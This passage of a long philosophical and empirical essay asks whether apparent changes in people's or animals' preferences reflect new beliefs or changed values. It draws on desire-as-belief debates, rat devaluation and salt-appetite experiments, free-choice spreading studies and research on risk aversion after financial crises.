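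Suppose Finn chooses between the two cakes on a hundred days. We can keep his utilities fixed and give him a new probability of pain every day, or keep the probability fixed and give him a new utility for chocolate cake every day. Both accounts need a hundred free parameters and both fit his choices perfectly, so we can't choose between them by counting parameters. A pure learner's beliefs must obey the no-drift condition, while no comparable law applies to tastes. This favours Stigler and Becker, but the condition excludes very little if we don't know what news Finn expected.

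Either account becomes simpler if something outside his choices supplies the numbers. If his doctor told him every morning how risky the cake was, we wouldn't have to invent the probabilities. If his choices changed only once, in the week he fell ill, a single change of values would explain them. We can also allow tastes to change only as much as the data require, as Adams and colleagues did for smokers.

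A result by two AI researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, suggests that the appeal to simplicity has a deeper problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), they divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes any mistakes the agent tends to make. We observe only the behaviour, and we have to work out both parts. At least three absurd explanations always fit:

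- the agent plans perfectly, and wants only to do exactly what it does;
- the agent plans as badly as possible, and wants the exact opposite;
- the agent wants nothing, and its planner simply produces the behaviour.

All three are about as simple as any explanation that fits, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation, on which Finn wants to be healthy but sometimes gives in to cake, contains more information because it also says which of his choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect it to be more complex than the absurd ones. A preference for simplicity won't lead us to it, even if we know what the agent would do in every situation.

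Suppose Finn resolves to eat an oatcake and then eats chocolate cake. Someone could say that his values changed at the counter, or that they stayed the same and he failed to act on them. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, we can't tell which is right from simplicity alone. We need assumptions about what people's behaviour normally reveals about their wants. If Finn says afterwards that he gave in and regrets it, we would usually believe him and call it a lapse. But his remark is also behaviour, and it is evidence of a lapse only if we assume that people who express regret generally mean it.

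## Could a change of values be a discovery about what one values?

A woman leaves her law firm after fifteen years and says that she never really wanted to be a lawyer. If she is right, her values stayed the same and her beliefs about them changed. Finn could similarly say of his oatcake that he has found out what he likes. Defenders of fixed values therefore don't have to find a fact about the world that the lawyer learned, because she may have learned something about herself.

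Some philosophers propose that a rational person's desires always match her beliefs about what is good. Any change in what she wanted would then come with a change in those beliefs, and there would be no separate change of values.

### Desire as belief

In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, Lewis (1999) describes a university department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend and would be a pleasant colleague. Meane is neither, but is a slightly better philosopher. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. David Hume held that only desires move us to act, and his opponents think that here a belief moved you against your desires. Lewis sided with Hume and replied that you also have a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate.

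The desire-as-belief thesis is one way of opposing Hume. For any proposition A, a rational agent satisfies

V(A) = P(A is good)

where V is the agent's desirability on a scale from 0 to 1. If you are 70% sure that it would be good for Meane to get the job, you desire it to degree 0.7. A woman who had come to care about animals in a new way would, if rational, also have come to believe that their welfare is good. Her one fixed value would be wanting whatever is good.

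Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, point out that we can read "A is good" as "A will satisfy my desires" rather than as a claim about objective goodness. The thesis is then about how well a rational person's desires fit her beliefs about her own tastes. Lewis's argument, if it works, refutes the thesis on both readings.

### Lewis's argument

Lewis gave a simpler version of his argument in a second paper, in 1996. It goes like this:

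1. The thesis must hold after the agent learns something as well as before.
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. Bradley and Stefánsson call this invariance.
3. When you learn A by conditioning, your new probability that A is good is your old probability that A is good given A. By step 1, this is also your new desire for A, and by step 2 it equals your old desire. So P(A is good) = P(A is good given A), which means that the truth of A is no evidence about whether A is good.
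4. Even if this is so at first, you can learn something that makes it false.

Suppose you think that Meane has a 50% chance of getting the job and that there is a 50% chance that this would be good, and you treat the two as independent. Then the dean, who knows the result and whose judgement you trust completely, remarks that either Meane got the job or it would have been good if Meane had. This rules out one of the four cases:

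| | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and this isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss gets the job, and Meane would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss gets the job, and Meane wouldn't have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

You now give a probability of 2/3 to the claim that Meane's appointment would be good. But your probability for that claim, given that Meane got the job, is still 1/2. According to the thesis, your desire for the appointment is 2/3 and will drop to 1/2 when you hear that it happened, which contradicts step 2.

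So we have to give up the thesis, invariance or conditioning, and Lewis gave up the thesis. It doesn't help to weaken the thesis to say that desires are only roughly equal or proportional to beliefs about goodness. Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the gap can be large enough to refute even this version.

### Three ways out, and what they cost

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but notice that it treats "A is good" as the same claim before and after the agent learns something. They suggest that "good" may be indexical, like "here", so that what it refers to depends on the speaker's state of mind. For example, "A is good" might mean "I approve of A". When the dean's remark changes your state of mind, it can also change which proposition "Meane's appointment is good" expresses, in which case the proof fails.

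Lewis foresaw this move and thought it too easy, because if we may choose a new proposition for every state of mind, we can nearly always find one with the right probability. The larger problem for our question is that the move leaves no room for changes of mind. If "good" means "what I approve of now", a man who called meat good last year and calls it bad today has reported two attitudes. Both reports may be true, so he hasn't rejected his old claim. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume their minds work alike can still treat a difference in attitudes as a sign that someone is mistaken. That gives them a reason to argue, but it doesn't make the man's approval last year a false belief.

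Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the claims fixed and restrict how they are related. They describe each possible world by a factual state and an evaluative state, and set the world's probability to the product of the probabilities of those two states. A purely factual discovery then never changes what the agent believes about value. The dean's remark causes trouble because it mixes fact and value, and this construction doesn't require anyone to allow for such evidence.

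The drawback is that no fact can be evidence about what is good. Without a further restriction, even learning the winning number couldn't make anyone want a lottery ticket more. Bradley and List therefore think the thesis is least objectionable when it covers only complete descriptions of the facts. Even then, nothing the businessman saw or felt in the plane crash could give him a reason to revise his desire for any fully described outcome. Bradley and List don't insist that facts and values are always separable in this way, and they would drop invariance where the two aren't. Their example is an athlete who is good at the high jump and poor at sprinting. She would like the high jump to count for more in judging who is a good athlete, but if she learned that she was about to run a very fast 100 metres, she might prefer sprinting to count for more.

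Bradley and Stefánsson drop invariance altogether because it conflicts with Jeffrey's theory of desirability, in which Lewis stated his argument. Jeffrey's V(A) measures how welcome the news that A is true would be. A certain truth is no news, so its desirability is always 0. Suppose you think you have a 50% chance of surviving the day, and survival has a desirability of 10 and death −10. If your chance rises to 99%, the desirability of survival drops to 0.2 and that of death to −19.8. You still value your life as much as before, since the gap is still 20, but you already expect to survive, so hearing that you will is less welcome news. An observer who tracked only the desirability of survival would wrongly report that you had stopped caring about it.

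Lewis defended invariance by saying that a complete description of a world includes what is good in that world, so your own opinions about goodness can't affect how you value that world. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this requires descriptions that make claims about their own goodness, which an opponent of Hume need not accept. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also calls the argument unsound and tries to refute one of its assumptions using principles that Lewis held.

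The simple thesis has a worse problem, which doesn't depend on invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two of your friends fall overboard. You are, say, 95% certain that it would be good to save one of them. Saving both is about twice as desirable, so by the thesis you should be about 190% certain that saving both would be good, which is impossible. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, had proposed avoiding Lewis's argument by moving to causal decision theory, but Bradley and Stefánsson show that their example also refutes the simple causal version of the thesis.

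We need degrees of goodness as well as degrees of belief. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replaced the thesis with the idea that we should desire things to the extent of their expected goodness:

V(A) = sum over i of i × P(the world is good to degree i given A)

Suppose saving one friend is good to degree 5 and saving both is good to degree 10. You can be nearly certain of each claim and still want to save both friends twice as much as you want to save one.

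The remaining difficulty is that learning A moves the desirability of A to 0 but doesn't change any probability given A, so the right-hand side should stay the same. Bradley and Stefánsson solve this by letting the worlds that count as "good to degree 5" change along with V. They compare desirability with temperature, where the numbers are arbitrary until we choose a zero, and point out that the ranking of worlds can stay fixed while the numbers shift.

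This makes the formula consistent, but we can't use it to tell whether someone made a discovery. We read the degrees of goodness off the agent's current desirabilities, so the formula fits every agent that obeys Jeffrey's theory, including one that reverses its whole ranking of worlds overnight. A new desire can be a discovery only if something was true before the agent believed it, and for many tastes there is an obvious candidate for what that was.

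### An unfamiliar fruit

Gwen has never eaten durian. She thinks there is a 30% chance that she would love it, a outcome worth 10 to her, and a 70% chance that she would hate it, an outcome worth −5. Eating durian therefore has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−5) = −0.5 for her, and she doesn't buy any. One day a friend gives her a piece and she loves it. Her palate was like this all along, so her values are the same and she knows them better. Broome's formula also works this way if we read "good" as "satisfying to me".

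Hugo has never eaten durian either. He first tries it at a party where he is extremely happy, and he loves it from then on. If he had first tried the same piece in a dentist's waiting room, he would have been indifferent to durian for life. After their first taste, Gwen and Hugo both start buying durian and say they have found out that they love it.

Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, an essay on how people's values change, suggests asking whether the change could have gone another way. If it couldn't, a fixed, latent value may be unfolding. Hugo's taste could have gone another way, so by this criterion his values changed. This question is better than asking whether each of them would have liked durian a year earlier, because Hugo would have if somebody had held the party then.

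The criterion isn't quite right as a definition, though. If a drug made everyone crave it after a single dose, the craving would be inevitable, but the first dose would have produced it, and nobody would say the users had discovered a craving they already had. The criterion can also fail in the other direction, since Gwen might have got a rotten piece and concluded that she hated durian.

We could still use it in an experiment. Give a hundred people their first durian, half at a party and half in a waiting room. If the party group likes it more, this proves little, because an unpleasant setting can mislead people about a taste they already have. So we go on serving durian to both groups in ordinary surroundings. People like Gwen should come to agree as the first impression is outweighed by fifty later ones. If a gap between the groups remains, the first piece probably did more than inform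 them. (A follower of Stigler and Becker could still say that the party left people with a stock of pleasant memories that makes durian more rewarding.)

We could also look for signs of the taste before people have eaten any durian. If a test of their taste receptors predicted who would love it in either setting, that would be evidence for a taste like Gwen's.

It is harder to find anything like a taste receptor for moral and political values. Ammann describes a child who finds all violence atrocious. The child may become a pacifist, or may decide that a strong state is the best way to limit violence. A defender of fixed values can say that one of these positions was latent in the child and we couldn't see which. Ammann replies that this hidden value doesn't help us predict anything, and that if the child really could have ended up with either position, depending on its experiences, then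 growing up changed its values.

### Experiences that change the person who has them

The philosopher L. A. Paul wrote in 2014 about what she calls transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent. In Ammann's summary, these change a person permanently and fundamentally, often changing what they value as well, in ways they can hardly imagine in advance.

Such an experience can give a person new information and change her values at the same time. Suppose a woman who loved travelling has a child and no longer minds staying at home. Perhaps she had always been someone who would value loving a child above travel, and didn't know what it was like. Or perhaps having the child made her care. To decide, we would ask whether her new choices fit her old values, given what she now knows. But she may be unable to learn what it is like to love her own child without having the experience, and the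 experience may replace the old values we wanted to test. A description, or a week with a friend's baby, would give her only part of the information. This is a much bigger obstacle than we faced with the durian, which a person can taste in small pieces.

Agnes Callard, another philosopher whom Ammann discusses, uses the word "aspiration" for trying to acquire a value. Someone may try to learn to appreciate fine cooking, for example, with only a vague idea of what is good about it. Ammann imagines a man called Garry who comes to love poetry this way, and considers the objection that he only ever valued pleasure and has found another source of it. If that is right, Garry should be willing to give up poetry for a pastime he knows to be slightly more pleasant. If he refuses, he seems to value poetry for its own sake. We would still need to know whether he already did so before he had read any,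 and his vague early interest is weak evidence on that point.

### Valuing something that doesn't exist

Losing a religion looks like a change of belief about the world, but people who lose their religion often seem to lose their values too. Of the two believers in the first section, the one who obeys God only to do good would lose a derived preference for obedience and keep doing good for the same reason as before.

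The other wants above all to obey God. Suppose that if God exists and commands him to help a neighbour, helping is worth 10 to him and refusing is worth −10, and that if there is no God he doesn't care either way. When he is 90% sure that God exists, helping is worth 9 and refusing −9, so he would sacrifice up to 18 units to help. When he is only 1% sure, he would sacrifice at most 0.2. His utilities haven't changed, but in practice he has almost stopped caring about his neighbour.

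Many people who lose their faith go on making large sacrifices for others. Either they had other reasons all along or they acquired new ones. We could try to find out by asking them, while they still believe, whether they would want their neighbour to get help if there were no God. Someone who says yes, and later helps as an atheist, has probably kept the same values. If someone sincerely says no and later helps anyway, that is evidence of a change, but not very strong evidence, because a devout person may say no out of loyalty to God without having imagined a godless world in any detail.

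Others may say that the question makes no sense to them, because by "good" they mean what God wants. Jeffrey's theory has an equivalent. It defines desirability only for propositions with a positive probability, so if a believer is completely certain that God exists, the theory assigns no desirability to anything that happens in a world without God. We then have no earlier value to compare with the later one. Conditioning couldn't have produced the loss of faith either, since it never raises a probability from zero.

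### Situations that nobody had considered

Ammann argues that gaps of this kind are common. Like Strohmaier and Messerli, Ammann thinks people's minds are too limited to hold an attitude to everything in advance, so they have to form new attitudes when they meet wholly new situations. Ammann counts forming a new attitude in this way as a change of values.

People who seem to acquire a new value may only be extending the values they have. Ammann answers that the new value could have been latent only if the person's mind already contained some representation of everything they would ever evaluate, which is unrealistic. This requirement is too strong, because someone who dislikes causing pain can apply that attitude to an animal she has never heard of, just as she can use a ruler on an object she has never seen. Her new judgement about the animal may come from a value she already had.

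The argument works better when the old values don't settle the matter. In another of Ammann's examples, Clara thinks of honesty as not saying anything false, and later decides that it also excludes misleading people with true statements. She might instead have made an exception for white lies. If we found several people who had always agreed with Clara about honesty, told them everything she knew, and saw them reach different conclusions and stick to them, it would be hard to maintain that their shared old value had determined the answer. But we could never be sure that they had agreed about every earlier case.

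Whether Clara's values changed then depends on whether filling a gap counts as a change. Ammann says it does, and that even adding a value while keeping all the old ones counts. Defenders of fixed values could allow additions and claim only that people never reverse a ranking they already had. We can test this weaker claim by checking whether people still rank the old outcomes in the same order, without deciding what to say about new situations.

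### Tastes as finished learning

Economists might treat all this as part of one process. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) models a consumer who can process only a limited amount of information, and suggests in passing that we read the consumer's utility as learned from experience. It matches the fixed utility of the textbooks only once the learning has converged. Calling tastes fixed then means that learning has settled, which is a reasonable idealisation if the environment has been stable for long enough. On this view, we should expect people's tastes to change after they emigrate, and then to change more slowly.

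But a utility can settle without having been discovered. Bhandari proves his results for a utility that has already converged, and leaves the case where it depends on the consumer's history for later work. That case matters here because an agent that conditions on two pieces of evidence ends up with the same probabilities whichever comes first. Suppose two groups of people with the same starting opinions try the same ten foods, one group in the reverse order, and settle on different tastes. If each food gave both groups the same information, learning can't explain the difference. A defender of fixed values would have to argue that some of the foods gave the groups different information, perhaps because durian tastes different to someone who has just eaten something sweet.

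## Can experiments change what someone wants while beliefs stay the same?

An observer who only watches people's choices has to work out whether their beliefs or their values changed. An experimenter can try to change just one of the two. Psychologists first did this with rats. A rat can't report its beliefs, but the experimenter knows almost everything it has had a chance to learn.

### Spoiling a reward

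Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), they did this with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The rats then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food. Those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others.

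The experimenters withheld food during the test so that the rats couldn't learn anything new about the lever. If a rat had pressed and received a pellet it now disliked, it could have learned from that to stop pressing. Both groups had an aversion, and a later check showed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite can't explain why one group pressed less. The rats in that group must have combined two things they learned separately, that the lever produces a certain food and that this food is nasty. Psychologists call the procedure outcome devaluation.

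*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a companion procedure, contingency degradation, which changes the link between the action and the food. The animal first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then delivers the same food whether or not it presses, and the animal presses less, although the food is as good as before.

We can write what a rat gains by pressing as

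gain = [P(food if it presses) − P(food if it doesn't)] × u(food)

Here are some invented numbers:

| | P(food if it presses) | P(food if it doesn't) | u(food) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| After devaluation | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After degradation | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 1 |

If pressing takes 2 units of effort, the rat presses after training and stops after either procedure. Someone who saw only the lever couldn't tell the last two rows apart, just as the neighbour at the window couldn't tell why the walker took the umbrella. The experimenter can tell them apart because they chose which number to change.

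### Did the rats' values change?

Devaluation changes how much the rat wants the food, but this want could be a derived preference, like Finn's preference for chocolate cake before his gallstones. Perhaps the rat has always hated being ill and has learned that this food makes it ill.

Balleine and Dickinson tested this idea in the early 1990s. They let thirsty rats press a lever for sugar water in a single session and then made them ill once. When tested later, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again beforehand. If they had learned that sugar water brings illness, they should have pressed less even without that taste. The result suggests that the illness had made the drink disgusting, and that the rats didn't know this until they tried it.

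Another psychologist, Robert Rescorla, found that rats would give up an action without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues thought the difference might depend on how close the action was to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Half the rats were given lithium chloride, which made them ill, immediately afterwards. The other half were given it six hours later, which earlier work had shown was too late to put rats off the drink. The next day, the rats that had been made ill immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the drink again made rats perform the first action less often too.

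Thirst gives similar results. In *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation* (Lopez and Paredes-Olay, 1999), 28 rats learned to press a lever for a sweet drink while they had plenty of water. Half of them were thirsty when the experimenters later tested them without giving any drink. Thirst increased pressing only in rats that had already tried the drink while thirsty. When pressing produced the drink again, the thirsty rats pressed more than the others, whether or not they had that earlier experience.

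So a rat may need to find out what a drink is worth to it, much as Gwen had to taste durian. But the injections changed how the rats reacted to sugar water, while Gwen's palate stayed the same. A defender of fixed values can reply that the rats have only ever wanted pleasant tastes and that sugar water stopped providing one. Devaluation can therefore separate how much a rat values a reward from its beliefs about how to get it, but it can't show whether a fundamental preference changed.

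### Habits

If a rat presses out of habit, its pressing doesn't show what it wants. Psychologists call an action habitual if it no longer depends on the present value of its result. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a series of experiments, beginning with Adams's, in which moderately trained rats pressed less after the result was devalued, but extensively trained rats kept pressing.

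Habits can hide a change of values or make it seem to happen at the wrong time. Suppose a commuter buys coffee at the same café every morning, gradually stops liking coffee, and keeps buying it until the café closes a year later. We would see the change in behaviour when the café closed, and might attribute it to the closure.

It is unclear how often this happens. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that in many studies, actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that researchers can mistake a deliberate action for a habit if they haven't devalued the outcome enough. If u(food) in the table had fallen only from 10 to 6, the gain from pressing would still be 3, which is more than the 2 units of effort, so a rat that cared only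 about the result would keep pressing. Researchers need to check separately how much the subject still wants the outcome before they can call its behaviour a habit.

### Wanting salt for the first time

In the devaluation experiments, the rats had at least one bad experience connected with the food. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) reversed what 12 rats wanted without any such experience.

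Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall, a tube squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into a rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third lever signalled nothing. The rats didn't have to press any of them. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

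After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that imitate the effects of sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They showed no more interest than before in the other two levers, so the drugs hadn't just made all levers more attractive. When the rats tasted the strong salt solution later that day, they showed many more signs of enjoying it than they ever had. That night they had free access to a weaker solution and drank about 21 millilitres, compared with under 3 normally.

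Twelve rats is a small sample, but the result agrees with earlier work. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes experiments in which rats short of sodium sought out a sour or bitter liquid that had once been mixed with salt, although they hadn't tasted salt since the shortage began.

Learning about salt can't explain this, because everything the rats had learned about that lever gave them a reason to avoid it. So the experiment is a counterexample to the idea that preferences change only in response to new information. But the value-stability claim also allows preferences to change with circumstances, so the experiment is not yet a counterexample to it. The rats may have valued salt for a sodium-deprived body all along, just as a person may always value lemonade in hot weather.

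*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* formalizes this explanation by modeling salt appetite with a "drive function" that tracks how far the body is from its ideal state. In a simplified version, the ideal sodium level is 100, the drive is the distance from 100, and the value of a dose of salt is how much it reduces the drive.

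| | Sodium before | Sodium after | Change in drive | Worth of the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rat | 100 | 110 | from 0 to 10 | −10 |
| Depleted rat | 80 | 90 | from 20 to 10 | +10 |

The same function makes the salt bad in the first row and good in the second. It also implies that the attraction should disappear once the rat's sodium is back to normal. Several days later, when the rats had recovered, the salt lever had indeed lost most of its appeal, even though they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test. Robinson and Berridge say that its value "partly flipped back", but the incomplete return doesn't have to mean that the rats' values had changed, because they may have remembered the one time the solution tasted pleasant.

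The better explanation therefore seems to be that the rats' values are fixed and include getting salt when they are low on sodium. We can measure their sodium levels, and the explanation also works for rats that have never been low on sodium before. Stronger evidence for a change of values would be a rat that kept seeking salt long after its sodium had returned to normal, without having learned anything good about salt in the meantime.

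Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with reports that rats newly short of sodium would not work for salt until they had tasted it in that state. If a rat rushes towards a signal for salt but won't work for salt, measuring its approach and measuring its work would lead to different conclusions about its utilities. We therefore have to decide which behaviour expresses a rat's values before we can say that they changed.

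### Do people come to like what they choose?

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate some items, choose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rate the items again. On average, they rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected item lower. Psychologists call this effect spreading and have repeated the experiment, known as the free-choice paradigm, many times. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable about having turned down something with good points and so come to like it less. If this is right, choosing changes what people want even though they have learned nothing new about the items.

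Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the same pattern can appear even if nobody's preferences change. They assumed only that ratings and choices both depend partly on what people like, and that ratings are not perfectly accurate.

Suppose 100 people each rate posters A and B 6. Half of them like A slightly more and half like B slightly more, but their first ratings were too hasty to show this. Each person then chooses the poster they prefer and rates both again, this time accurately.

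| | First rating of A and B | Choice | Second rating of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people who prefer A | 6 and 6 | A | 7 and 5 |
| 50 people who prefer B | 6 and 6 | B | 5 and 7 |

In both rows, the chosen poster has gained a point and the rejected one has lost a point, so the spread is 2. But nobody's preferences changed, and the average rating of each poster is still 6. The spread appears because the researcher sorts the ratings by what people chose, and their choices show which poster they liked better all along. Even if a fifth of the people accidentally picked the poster they liked less, the spread would be 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

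Many researchers compared the choosers with a control group that rated everything twice without choosing. They left out choosers who picked the item they had first rated lower, on average about a quarter of them. But they couldn't do the same for the control group, because nobody knew what its members would have chosen. So the remaining choosers were more likely than the control group to have a real preference for the item they had rated higher.

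A version of the experiment for young children and monkeys has a similar flaw. Researchers found three stickers, A, B and C, that a child seemed to like equally. The child chose between A and B, and then between the rejected sticker and C. Only 37% of the children chose the sticker they had rejected. The researchers had expected 50% if rejecting a sticker had no effect, so they concluded that rejecting it had made the children like it less.

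Chen and Risen replied that 50% was the wrong figure. If a child has even slight preferences among the three stickers, there are six possible rankings. A child who chooses A over B probably has one of the three rankings that put A above B: ABC, ACB or CAB. In two of these, C is above B. So we should expect only about a third of the children to choose B the second time, even if their preferences never change.

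### Separating choosing from liking

Chen and Risen's solution was to have the control group choose too, but only after the second ranking. Participants in both groups ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. The other group made this choice after the first ranking and before the second. The table gives the spread, which is the number of places the chosen print rose plus the number the rejected print fell.

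| | Chose before the second ranking | Chose after it |
|---|---|---|
| First study (80 students) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second study (100 students) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

Choosing can't have caused the spread in the last column, since those participants hadn't yet chosen and didn't know they would. In the first study, the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. In the second, where participants knew they would receive the print they chose, the difference was larger but narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

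These studies give stronger evidence that the artefact exists than that choosing has no effect. The difference in the second study was about 0.38 standard deviations, and a study with 100 participants would miss a real effect of that size about half the time.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is false as stated, though a version holds in a particular case. Chen and Risen's assumptions therefore don't guarantee spreading, but fixed preferences can still produce it, as in the poster example. In the groups that chose last, spreading occurred before people chose. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complained that researchers were still publishing studies that used the old design without addressing the problem.

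*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that did correct for it, with 2,191 participants in total. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence that researchers had held back studies with disappointing results. If spreading follows a bell curve, an effect of this size means that someone who had just chosen would show more of it than someone in a proper control group about 61% of the time.

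This is good evidence of a modest effect, but the effect may not occur with every kind of choice. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large online experiment on decisions under risk that found no support for the idea that merely choosing something makes people prefer it. The researchers registered their plans in advance and gave participants a financial incentive.

Even where the effect is real, it may be a change of belief. People may notice something about a print while deciding, or infer from their choice that they must like it. Chen and Risen allow for this kind of learning. A participant who thinks "I picked the Monet, so I suppose I prefer it" has revised a belief about their own taste, as the former lawyer did when she decided she had never wanted to be a lawyer.

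Experiments with blind choices make this explanation harder to accept. In these experiments, people pick an item without knowing which one they are picking, so their choice can't reveal what they already liked. A pure learner who understood the procedure would therefore give the same ratings afterward, on average. But Alós-Ferrer and Shi point out that spreading has occurred there too.

A defender of fixed values could still say that the participants mistook their pick for a sign of some hidden preference. We could test this by telling some of them afterwards that their pick had been no better than a coin toss. If they had only drawn a mistaken conclusion about their taste, their ratings should return to their earlier level. If they believed us and still liked the item more, that would be better evidence that picking it had changed what they wanted.

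## Do people's attitudes to risk and delay change, or only their expectations?

Economists have studied the dislike of risk and the dislike of waiting, which affect much more of a person's life than how much they like an art print. A risk-averse person may take €4,000 for certain over a 50% chance of €10,000, although the gamble pays €5,000 on average. Expected utility theory explains this choice by the gaps between the person's utilities for different sums of money, so a change in those gaps is a change of values. But people also turn down risks because they expect them to go badly.

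### Growing up in a bad market

People who lived through the Great Depression are said to have avoided the stock market afterwards. Malmendier and Nagel, in *Depression Babies*, tested whether the stock returns people live through affect their willingness to take financial risk, using American household surveys from the 1960s to 2007. They calculated the returns over each household head's lifetime and estimated from the data how much weight to give recent and early years. Households that had experienced better returns said they were willing to take more financial risk. They were also more likely to own stocks, and if they owned any, they put more of their money into them.

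Malmendier and Nagel controlled for age, wealth, income and the year of the survey, so they compared how the gap between young and old changed over time. In the early 1980s, for example, young people had experienced mostly poor returns, while older people had also lived through better decades.

The effects are large. American stocks lost about 36% in 2008 after inflation, roughly 44 percentage points below their long-run average return of 8.2%. That year has a weight of 6.7% in a 30-year-old's experienced return, so it lowered that return by about 0.067 × 44 = 3 percentage points. By Malmendier and Nagel's estimates, this should reduce the share of 30-year-olds who own stocks from about 20% to about 14%. The weight falls to 3.8% by age 40 and 1.7% by age 60.

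Malmendier and Nagel did not try to work out whether experience changes preferences or beliefs. The published version of *Depression Babies* adds that people who had experienced poor stock returns were more pessimistic about future ones, so beliefs probably explain at least part of the effect. Poor returns on either stocks or bonds kept people out of that asset but not the other, which also suggests a change in beliefs, because people who had come to dislike risk in general should have avoided both.

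If pessimism is the explanation, investors are learning in an odd way, because they give more weight to the returns of the 1930s if they lived through them. Anyone can look up those returns, and investors who used all the available records would weight them the same either way. A defender of fixed values can accept this, since people may have stable values and still neglect evidence.

### What stated odds control for

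Researchers can avoid confusing pessimism about stocks with risk aversion by asking about a lottery with known odds. They find the smallest sum that a person would accept instead of the lottery and subtract it from the lottery's average payout. The difference is the risk premium, and a higher premium means more risk aversion. If researchers ask the person twice, and the person accepts both times that the odds are 50%, a change in the premium can't come from a new belief about the lottery.

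A change in someone's choices about risk can still come from other parts of their life. Suppose an investor's utility is the square root of all the money they have, and a lottery offers a 50% chance of €10,000.

| Investor's situation | Risk premium |
|---|---|
| €20,000 in savings | €253 |
| €10,000 in savings | €429 |
| €20,000 in savings, and a 20% chance that a flood will take it all | €1,175 |
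| €20,000 in savings, but utility is now the logarithm of money | €505 |

The utility function is the same in the first three rows, so only the last row involves a change of values. In the third row, the investor has become cautious about the lottery because of an unrelated danger, which economists call a background risk. The flood would not take the prize, so a guaranteed sum is especially valuable. Before attributing a higher premium to changed values, researchers need to know what has happened to people's wealth and what else they are worried about.

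### Italian investors and a horror film

In 2007, a large Italian bank surveyed 1,686 of its customers. For *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (2017), Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales had 666 of them interviewed again in June 2009, after the financial crisis. The customers imagined choosing between two doors, one with €10,000 behind it and the other with nothing, or taking a known sum instead. The risk premium is the gap between the gamble's expected value of €5,000 and the smallest sum a customer would take instead. Its average rose from €973 to €2,215, and its median from €1,000 to €3,500. The share of customers who wanted no risk in their investments rose from 16% to 43%.

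The bank's records made it possible to check several explanations that don't involve values:

- **Lost wealth.** Among the 295 customers who had made no financial loss, the average premium still rose from €649 to €2,260.
- **Threatened income.** Government employees and pensioners had little reason to fear for their incomes, but their risk aversion rose about as much as other people's.
- **Pessimism about stocks.** The average expected return for the coming year fell from 7.3% to 4.5%, but changes in people's expectations had no significant correlation with changes in their risk aversion.

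The last check is weaker than it looks. Many customers struggled with the question about returns, and some answered that the most a €10,000 investment could be worth in a year was zero. Such errors can hide a real correlation. Also, 27% of the customers who answered the question in 2007 refused to in 2009, perhaps because they no longer knew what to expect. Those who refused had become more cautious about investing, but not about the doors.

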